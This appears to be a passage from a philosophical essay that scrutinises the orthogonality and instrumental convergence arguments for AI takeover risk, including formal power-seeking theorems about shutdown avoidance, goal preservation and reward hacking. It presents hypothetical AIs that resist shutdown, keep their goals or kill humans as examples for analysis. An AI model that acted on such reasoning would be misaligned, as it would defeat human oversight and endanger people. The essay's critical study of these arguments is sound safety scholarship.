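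Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence, but his model assumes that agents have goals. He gives each agent a *utility function*, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible outcome, and assumes that the agent maximises its expected value. Because we don't know what the agent wants, he treats its utility function as random. If the numbers come from a continuous range, the probability that every outcome gets the same number is zero, so the model effectively leaves out agents that don't care what happens. This is a reasonable way to work out what agents with unknown goals would do, but not whether a given system has goals.

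### The risk argument in numbered premises

Bostrom concludes from orthogonality that we can't assume a superintelligence would share human values, and from convergence that we can't assume one with a harmless-sounding goal would leave people alone. An AI that only wants to calculate pi might cooperate with people while that helps, but it would turn on them once it expected that destroying humanity would let it calculate more decimals. *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes his stronger claim from 2014 that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

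With its premises written out, the argument looks something like this:

1. People will build an AI that is extremely good at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
2. The AI has a final goal and acts on it. (The missing premise enters here.)
3. The goal reaches far enough into the future, and justifies enough effort, to make survival and extra resources useful. (The missing premise has to be at least this strong.)
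4. The goal may well be one that people wouldn't endorse, because high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and engineers will find it hard to instil them. (Orthogonality supports the part about intelligence.)
5. Survival and resources would help the AI to achieve most goals of this kind. (This is the first half of convergence.)
6. The AI will recognise this and pursue them at humanity's expense, because nothing else it values outweighs them.
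7. People won't be able to stop it.
8. So building the AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

Someone could accept both theses and still expect the AI to sit idle like the route planner. Even if a user gives it a goal, the task may end too soon for survival or extra resources to help.

Some versions of the argument state the missing premise openly. Thorstad sets out one by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk. Its first step is that building AI systems that are both powerful and "agentic" will become possible and affordable, and its second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but expects people to choose to build agents because systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour. His example is a program that takes an objective from a user, has a language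 model plan how to achieve it, and carries out the plan automatically. Since the user supplies the objective, we would still need to know whether the system keeps pursuing it after the task ends.

### Goals with limits

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of the convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligence can serve a goal of limited scope and duration, and survival and resources would not help it achieve many such goals. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a more intelligent translator could have the same goal. Any effort it spent on long-term survival would be wasted, and engineers who optimise a system for its task would tend to remove such waste.

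Even a narrow goal can give an AI reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less valuable than the last, but if checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, another check is always worthwhile. Drexler himself recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that an AI with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

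How long an AI keeps checking its work depends on what it gives up for each check. Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that the AI has made a mistake, and each check halves the remaining chance. The $n$th check then raises the probability of success by $0.01 \times 2^{-n}$. If each check uses resources that the AI values as much as a 0.01% chance of success, the first six checks are worthwhile, but the seventh isn't, because it adds only about 0.008%. If the AI gives up nothing by checking, it never stops.

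Bostrom explicitly assumes in his example that there is no relevant cost, while Drexler has in mind tasks that a system must finish without undue cost or delay, so both can be right about their own cases. The important question is how often people will build AIs without such limits. Drexler holds that essentially all practical tasks have natural limits or could have them. That seems true of translating a book or designing a bridge, but less so of running a company, and Drexler himself says that autonomous corporations maximising profit without constraint could create enormous risks.

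Drexler also questions whether every intelligent system has a goal of the relevant kind. The convergence thesis concerns agents, but systems that prove theorems, translate books or optimise designs need not be agents in any conventional sense. More broadly, he proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, of which agents are only one class.

Drexler also explains how a system can appear to seek survival without having that goal. Self-driving cars avoid crashes, and people tend to keep software that provides a valuable service. He calls such tendencies *tropisms*, a word biologists use for the way plants grow towards light. Inferring a "will" from them would be like attributing a will to an economy. So if an AI acts in ways that preserve it, we still have to find out whether it is planning for a goal that its survival would serve.

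### Two kinds of intelligence, or one

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this premise requires *general intelligence*, the human kind to a greater degree. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is true only of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the premises use different senses of the word, the argument is invalid.

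Müller and Cannon hold that a general intelligence can step back from its task and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general is a weaker example than the chess player, because she reconsiders how to win the war but never questions the aim of winning it.

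Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They list fourteen thoughts and argue that the standard argument arbitrarily allows it only the first four:

- *Accessible:* It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. It can't win if someone turns it off. Dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals. Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.
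- *Not accessible:* The other ten include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing its opponent would hurt her and is therefore something to avoid, that world domination may cause suffering and violate rights, that killing all humans has negative utility, that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others.

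They ask why a program that can work out that the off switch is relevant to Go would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can hardly think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He argues that a superintelligence could consider every thought on the list, because people can, but would accept only the true ones. For an agent that cares only about Go, he argues, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so it is false that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. The agent would reject that statement as it would any other false statement.

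This answer works for the evaluative thoughts if we accept Häggström's reading of the terms. The factual ones need a simpler answer, which is that AlphaGo+++ could know that stabbing its opponent would hurt her and still not care. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues more generally that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them.

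Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he expects that it would rarely change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would judge the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, because that is its present goal, and so it would usually keep that goal. In one of his exceptions, switching would lead to more paperclips because a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in its path if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees.

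*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may show that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. But a paperclip maximiser still deciding what to do could predict that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, and that seems to be enough for Häggström's argument.

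Häggström concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel it to follow them. He doubts that all three are true. Dung argues that even the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate those who make them wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who hold this view would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

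This dispute is about whether an AI would revise a goal it already has. In the example, AlphaGo+++ is trying to win at Go from the start. Müller and Cannon ask why the real AlphaGo isn't an existential risk, and they consider whether it would need more instrumental intelligence or a wider domain to become one. They don't consider the simpler answer that it has no standing goal of winning at Go and chooses moves only when somebody runs it.

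Near the end of their paper, Müller and Cannon remark that a superintelligent AI might lack motivation altogether. They ask whether such an AI is possible and whether it would pose an existential risk, but leave both questions open. Häggström defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve, so an AI that isn't acting to achieve anything has no goals. His account of intelligence doesn't rule out such an AI. He even says it is open to debate whether people have final goals, and people are the standard example of general intelligence.

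The two positions have different implications for an AI that starts without a goal. If Häggström is right that an agent judges possible goals by the goal it already has, this AI would have nothing to judge them by and presumably would never choose a goal. If Müller and Cannon are right that reason can tell which goals are worthwhile, and if that insight also motivates, the AI could reason its way to a goal. But that goal would be worthwhile, which isn't the kind the risk argument depends on unless ethics favours human extinction, a possibility Müller and Cannon briefly consider.

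### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. In a footnote to his definition of AI, he writes, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." His informal test is that an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

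The ball in the bowl seems to pass this test too. This does little to weaken Armstrong's argument, because his examples are agents that clearly plan. But anyone who used the test to establish the missing premise would show only that a system has goals in a sense too weak to predict that it will seek resources.

Armstrong's simplest argument uses AIXI, which would pursue any reward signal. Since AIXI can't exist in the real world, he imagines a similar being with unlimited resources that sets out to design a physically possible AI with some goal G. Anyone who denies that such an AI could exist has to hold that even this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail if it had a million years and huge resources.

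Armstrong also describes ways for people to build AIs with unusual goals. One is to combine a human-level AI that badly wants to survive with a simple program that erases it unless it makes progress towards a goal G. This is like holding a gun to someone's head, which changes what they do without making them any less clever. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Even if intelligent machines did tend to drift towards some particular goal, designers who wanted a different one would know about the drift and try to prevent it.

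Another of Armstrong's arguments uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose people connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and picks the action that best achieves G. The combined system is a superintelligence with goal G, so he concludes that anyone who denies orthogonality must also deny that people could build Oracles.

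In this design, the Oracle provides the superhuman predictions and the other AI provides the goal. If the design is possible, then a system could make superhuman predictions without pursuing G, and perhaps without pursuing anything beyond a good answer to each question. The argument supports orthogonality but counts against inferring a goal from ability. It also suggests that adding a goal to an Oracle might be quite easy.

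### Whether ability and goals develop together

Some later critics of orthogonality doubt that intelligence and goals are separate enough to vary independently. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* endorses Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", the claim that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives an example from the game Minecraft. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. An agent also rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win, even though those rewards don't match what its engineers want.

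This evidence comes closer to supporting the missing premise, because it suggests that a training method can produce ability by encouraging an agent to pursue things. But it only concerns agents trained to act in a game, and it doesn't show that such an agent pursues anything once the game is over.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar claim about living things. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values. The paper dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are separate. If evolved intelligence does come with values, every intelligent animal pursues goals as well as being able to achieve them, which may be why it seems so natural to infer one from the other. But a machine can learn without having to find food or avoid predators,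 so it is much less clear that the same is true of AI.

Dung argues from current training methods instead. Engineers use some form of reinforcement learning on most leading AI systems, including commercial language models, and they can train a system to score well on almost any reward function. He suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended.

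Such cases are good evidence that considerable skill can serve a silly objective, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. They are weaker evidence that the system has a final goal, because the score need not be the system's own goal. Drexler denies that reinforcement learning systems seek reward. Dung only supposes that these systems have goals in a sense close enough to the one we would apply to a superintelligence, and he says it is harder to tell what would count as the final goal of an AI trained in other ways. He cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, which learn to reproduce the correct outputs for a set of examples, can't have goals. If Butlin is right, Bostrom's graph could not include such a system, however capable it became.

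## Power measured as average achievable value

Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources would help an agent with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and defined a quantity, *POWER*, to measure it. They proved that in many environments the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The proofs concern reward functions and positions, so conclusions about what any actual system will do require further premises.

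### The POWER of a position

A *Markov decision process* models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

Suppose a cleaning robot is at its charging point. One action switches it off for good. The other takes it into a hallway with doors to a kitchen, a bedroom and a study. At the next step it has to go through one of the doors, which then locks behind it forever.

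Let $R$ be a reward function on these states. The model discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The *optimal value* of a state $s$ is the largest expected total that any policy could collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

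For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the kitchen gives a reward of 1 at every step, the kitchen's value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

POWER averages optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward the agent gets for its current state, which its choices cannot affect. The fraction in front converts a total, which could grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into an amount per step.

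Now draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If "off" pays $r$ at every step, its optimal value is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $r$ and multiplying by the fraction leaves just $r$, which is 1/2 on average, so "off" has a POWER of 1/2. From the hallway, the best policy goes to whichever room pays most, and the same calculation leaves that room's reward. The highest of three uniform draws is 3/4 on average, so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4. (It may seem odd that a robot could collect rewards after it is off. But a reward function scores states of the world, and one of those states is a flat with a dead robot in it.)

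The proportion of reward functions that make the hallway the better choice depends on the discount rate, because the robot has to spend a step there before it reaches a room. With uniformly distributed rewards, the proportion is $1/2 + \gamma/4$, which is 52.5% when $\gamma$ is 0.1 and 72.5% when it is 0.9. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the proportion approaches 3/4, because only the final state matters and each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

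POWER doesn't depend on what the robot is trying to do. A robot that always heads for the kitchen has the same POWER at the charging point as one that always switches itself off, or one that chooses at random, because the formula uses the best result that any policy could achieve for each reward function. Like the ability reading, it describes what a system would get if it pursued that goal as well as possible. The formula doesn't identify any reward function as the robot's own, or imply that the robot has one. POWER scores a position that an agent could occupy, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores a particular agent.

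POWER assumes the best possible policy, so it can exaggerate what a real agent could do. For example, there is a policy of buying the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows of for each reward function. This brings a particular agent into the formula, but only as something that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so the second version still describes what the agent would do with each given goal.

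### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 3/4 depend on the distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 when the robot is off and 0 otherwise, "off" has a POWER of 1 and the hallway has a POWER of 0. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. If the four final states have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order, "off" gets the 0.9 in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. The claim that "most" reward functions favour the hallway rests on this kind of count, which must favour the hallway whatever rewards we start with.

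Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step in the long run. It compares two sets of long-run patterns, $A$ and $B$, where a pattern is the share of time an agent ends up spending in each state. For the robot, let $A$ contain "always in the kitchen", "always in the bedroom" and "always in the study", and let $B$ contain only "always off". The theorem has two conditions:

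- $A$ contains a copy of $B$, which means that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in $B$ into one in $A$. Swapping "off" with the kitchen does this here.
- Any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function has no states in common with the patterns in $A$ and $B$. The robot has no other long-run patterns, so this holds too.

If both conditions hold, then for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions,

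$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(A) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; P_{\mathcal{D}}(B)$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(A)$ is the probability that some pattern in $A$ is optimal. The inequality means that at least as many rearrangements of $\mathcal{D}$ put $A$ ahead of $B$ as put $B$ ahead of $A$. The idea behind the proof is to take any reward function that makes "off" the best final state and swap the rewards of "off" and the kitchen, which makes the kitchen the best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour "off" can't outnumber those that favour a room.

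Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave, so the theorem implies that optimal policies tend to avoid it when there are enough alternatives. Turner and colleagues give an example from Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left ends the game, while going in other directions keeps thousands of long-run patterns available. For most reward functions on the states of the game, the best policy avoids the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

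Sometimes the action that leads to less POWER is better for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards and almost no discounting, the second is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions. The first state gives access to one extra destination, but it is a detour for an agent heading to either of the other two. So it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner did call one of his early results "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable, and he softened his claims.

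### From reward functions to trained systems

Someone who wants to conclude from the theorem that a trained system will resist shutdown needs at least these further premises:

1. Training gives the system a goal that it acts on, and a reward function over states describes this goal well. (This is the missing premise.)
2. The goal is close to a random pick from the possible rearrangements.
3. The goal gives nearly as much weight to the distant future as to the present.
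4. The system finds a policy close to the best one for its goal.
5. The real situation has the symmetries that the theorem requires, and avoiding shutdown is physically possible.
6. The options that the system keeps open come at people's expense.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state of its environment. They also say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which a count of rearrangements leaves out. On the sixth premise, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but they don't yet have a formal account of when this happens.

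The first premise receives less attention. The paper formally models highly intelligent agents as following optimal policies, and an agent that follows the optimal policy for a reward function already does what would maximise that reward. This choice therefore builds the pursuit reading into the model.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) add a caution about the first premise in a footnote to a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They say that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals, since training on a reward need not produce an agent that seeks it. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) made the much bolder prediction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But he first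 asked readers to suppose that people have learned to build superhuman agents that optimise a specified or learned objective. That supposition includes the first premise, so the prediction can't support it.

### Decision procedures that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the outcome is in the set $A$. The procedure is *$n$-retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, there are $n$ rearrangements of $\theta$ that each make $B$ more likely than $A$. (The rearranged parameters also have to be allowed and distinct.) For any such procedure, they proved that at least $n$ times as many rearrangements favour $B$ as favour $A$:

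$$\big|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\big| \;\ge\; n\,\big|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|$$

For a cleaning robot that cares only about its final state, $A$ is "off", $B$ is the three rooms and $n$ is 3, because we can swap the reward for "off" with that of any room. This gives the earlier count of 18 orders against 6. The original theorem guaranteed only that the rooms would do at least as well as "off", so the new result also shows how strong the tendency is.

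The condition is so weak that a system without a goal can meet it. One example from Turner and Tadepalli is the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A program that picks one of these five actions at random picks something other than "down" 80% of the time, whatever $\theta$ is, so it counts as retargetable away from "down". Yet this program would usually die if every action except "down" were fatal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore distinguish procedures that are retargetable over immediate actions from those that are retargetable over final outcomes, and they consider only the second kind a serious concern.

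A route planner is retargetable over outcomes, with the address as its parameter. If most places in the region are across a bridge, the planner sends the driver over the bridge for most addresses. Someone who knew nothing about the driver's plans could use this regularity to predict traffic, even though the planner has no standing goal of crossing bridges.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, can't train an agent to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever the reward. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. The first room has a key, and the extra rooms have a sword. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two values makes it leave.

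This links ability to behaviour, but the ability belongs to the training process. A good algorithm could produce an agent for many different objectives, and for most of them that agent would leave the room. Whether the agent has a goal of its own is a separate question, on which Turner and Tadepalli offer what they call speculation. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may optimise goals represented inside it, and that different rewards would instil different goals. They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities.

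### Goals that fit the training

Turner's count includes many reward functions that training would rule out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only those in the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were the best ones in the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

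Suppose engineers train the cleaning robot in a flat downstairs, then carry it to the charging point upstairs, from which it can't get back. The rewards of the upstairs states didn't affect its training, so we can rearrange them and the resulting goal will still fit everything the robot did downstairs. Krakovna and Kramar prove that in such a situation at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where $n$ is the number of states it can reach and keep returning to. With three rooms this is at least 3/4, and with 99 rooms at least 99%.

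The result also requires non-negative rewards and enough weight on the future; for the robot, any $\gamma$ above 1/2 is enough. In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect a room's reward at every step, which makes shutdown look much worse than it does in Turner's model. With uniform rewards and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, 27.5% of reward functions favour switching off in Turner's version of the robot example. Fewer than 1 in 2,900 do if the agent collects the reward for "off" only once. If rewards could be negative, switching off would sometimes be the best way to stop losing points. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the model scores a world in which the agent is off, and an AI's competence does not determine that score.

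Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and would like future work to investigate how likely they are to hold. The first is that the agent learns a goal during training. The second is that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible set, which seems doubtful. A robot that learned to head for the kitchen downstairs would presumably head for the kitchen upstairs too, but a random choice ignores the resemblance between the two. Their paper improves on the original theorem by explaining how good behaviour in training could leave a goal undetermined in new situations, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal.

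### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

Thorstad argues that counting states gives absurd results. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are only three rooms, then with uniform rewards and almost no discounting, about 97% of reward functions make Dreamland the best place to go. If the theorem predicts what real agents will do, Dreamland easily solves the shutdown problem. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

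An agent with a goal about the outside world, such as a clean kitchen, would presumably avoid both Dreamland and the off switch, because neither gets the kitchen clean. The example therefore doesn't remove the worry about shutdown, but the worry now depends on the system having that kind of goal rather than on the count of states.

Thorstad's second objection is that a rearrangement of values can exist without being likely. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He argued similarly in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that we want to know what will happen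 given the choices engineers will actually make, and that a theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that engineers should use some judgement. Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply because it takes training into account, but it still assumes random choice for everything that training leaves open.

He also objects that POWER isn't the kind of power that should worry us. An agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown matters most if the agent is already doing something harmful, and the theorems don't show that it will be.

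In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would help an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He finds that her choices would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and allowing herself more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

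The third of these biases resembles Turner's result, and the cleaning robot shows how it arises. With little discounting, a random reward function is equally likely to favour "switch off" or "go to the kitchen" if we compare only those two plans. But three of the four possible plans begin in the hallway, so the best plan probably does too. Gallow and Turner disagree mainly about whether having more options amounts to power in any worrying sense. Gallow points out that more options require more deliberation and can cause resentment. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering humanity might even remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

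Gallow also raises the missing premise, asking why Sia couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of those things, or anything else. He considers this a fair concern about Bostrom's argument, but sets it aside and grants that she has desires.

Tarsney replies to both critics with a definition of power that doesn't use rewards. He compares the sets of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent could bring about from different positions. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. A surviving agent usually has more power in this sense than a dead one, since it could typically get the same lottery by doing nothing. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and will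 even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof uses a pair of options like these two games, each with four possible prizes. In the first game, the player rules out one prize and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, the player names a favourite and gets it with probability 1/2, and each of the others with probability 1/6. Someone who values three prizes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first game and 5/6 from the second. Someone who values one prize at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which game gives more useful power therefore depends on how many of the prizes the player values.

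Tarsney's result is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would appeal to agents with almost any goal. Even then, one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever anyone else suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

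### Making power the objective

Other researchers have used measures of power as objectives. The best known is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced as something a system could seek for itself. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes some number of steps later. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. The hallway's one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, because the robot could end up in any of three rooms. The one-step empowerment of "Off" is $\log_2 1$, which is zero.

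Turner and colleagues consider POWER the better measure for Markov decision processes. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. For the distinction between ability and pursuit, the important difference is how people use the two quantities. POWER in the hallway is 3/4 whatever the robot does. But if engineers program the robot to go wherever its empowerment one step ahead is greatest, it chooses the hallway every time, even without a cleaning task for which the hallway would be useful. If the program keeps running between tasks, having options is a standing goal, and the missing premise is true because engineers wrote that goal into the program.

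Turner's thesis instead uses a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals to restrain the agent. His method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, for instance, would be penalised because it can no longer do many of the things it could before. The method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds even when the other goals were random, and it worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules.

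An objective can also refer to other people's power. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham proposed making human power the objective of AI systems. Such a system would have a reason to gain abilities only to the extent that they increased what people could do. Its designers would still need to choose whose power counts, decide how to measure it, and check that the system had learned the intended objective.

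## Whether computing a plan is already pursuing its goal

The POWER of a position depends on the best policy available there, whether or not anyone works that policy out. A planner, by contrast, takes a goal, searches for a way to reach it and returns what it finds. Planning looks closer to pursuit than mere ability does, since the goal affects which options the program examines, but a program can find the fastest route to a hospital without doing anything to get anyone there.

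### A* search step by step

A* ("A star") is a search algorithm from 1968, and many route-finding programs use some version of it. It takes a map with travel times, a starting place, a *goal test* that checks whether a place is the destination, and an estimate of the time remaining from each place. For every place $n$ it has reached so far, it calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the time from the start to $n$ along the best route found so far, and $h(n)$ is the estimated time from $n$ to the destination. The program keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest $f$ and applies the goal test. If the place fails, the program *expands* it, which means adding to the list the places one road beyond it. As long as $h$ is never more than the true remaining time, the route to the first place that passes the test is at least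 as fast as any other.

Suppose a driver at the station types in the hospital as the destination. The market is 4 minutes from the station, the bridge 6 and the stadium 3. The actual time to the hospital is 9 minutes from the market and 5 from the bridge. The estimated time to the hospital is 5 minutes from the market, 4 from the bridge and 12 from the stadium.

| Step | Place examined | List afterwards, with $f$ in minutes |
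|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station | Market 4 + 5 = 9; bridge 6 + 4 = 10; stadium 3 + 12 = 15 |
| 2 | Market | Bridge 10; hospital via market 13 + 0 = 13; stadium 15 |
| 3 | Bridge | Hospital via bridge 11 + 0 = 11; hospital via market 13; stadium 15 |
| 4 | Hospital via bridge | Goal test passes; the program returns this route |

After step 2 the program has a 13-minute route to the hospital. It doesn't return that route yet, because the bridge could still lead to a faster one, and it does. The program never expands the stadium, although the stadium is the nearest place to the station.

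The map and the travel times are the same for every address. The destination appears only in the goal test and the estimate $h$. If the driver types in the stadium instead, the same code examines different locations and returns a different route. So the search does have a target, which is a list of roads that passes the goal test. The program finishes once it has that list, and nothing in its calculation depends on where the car then goes.

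It seems fair to say that for a few milliseconds the program pursues the goal of finding a route. But that goal is about its own output, and the arguments about risk depend on a goal about the outside world.

### Blocking the plan

One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to let the system return its plan, prevent anyone from carrying it out, and see what the system does. It might do nothing different. It might detect that the plan was blocked and make a new one for the same goal. Or it might act against whoever or whatever is blocking the plan.

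Suppose the police close the bridge a minute after the driver gets the route. The A* program has already finished, so it doesn't respond to the closure. If the driver asks again after the closure is added to the map, the program will return the 13-minute route through the market, but only because the driver started a second search. A planner with live guidance would start that search without being asked.

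The kind of block matters. A closed bridge gets in the way of the goal, so finding a way round it is a sign that the system is pursuing a goal it was given. Pressing "cancel" withdraws the goal, so if the system also found a way round the button, that would be a sign of a standing goal.

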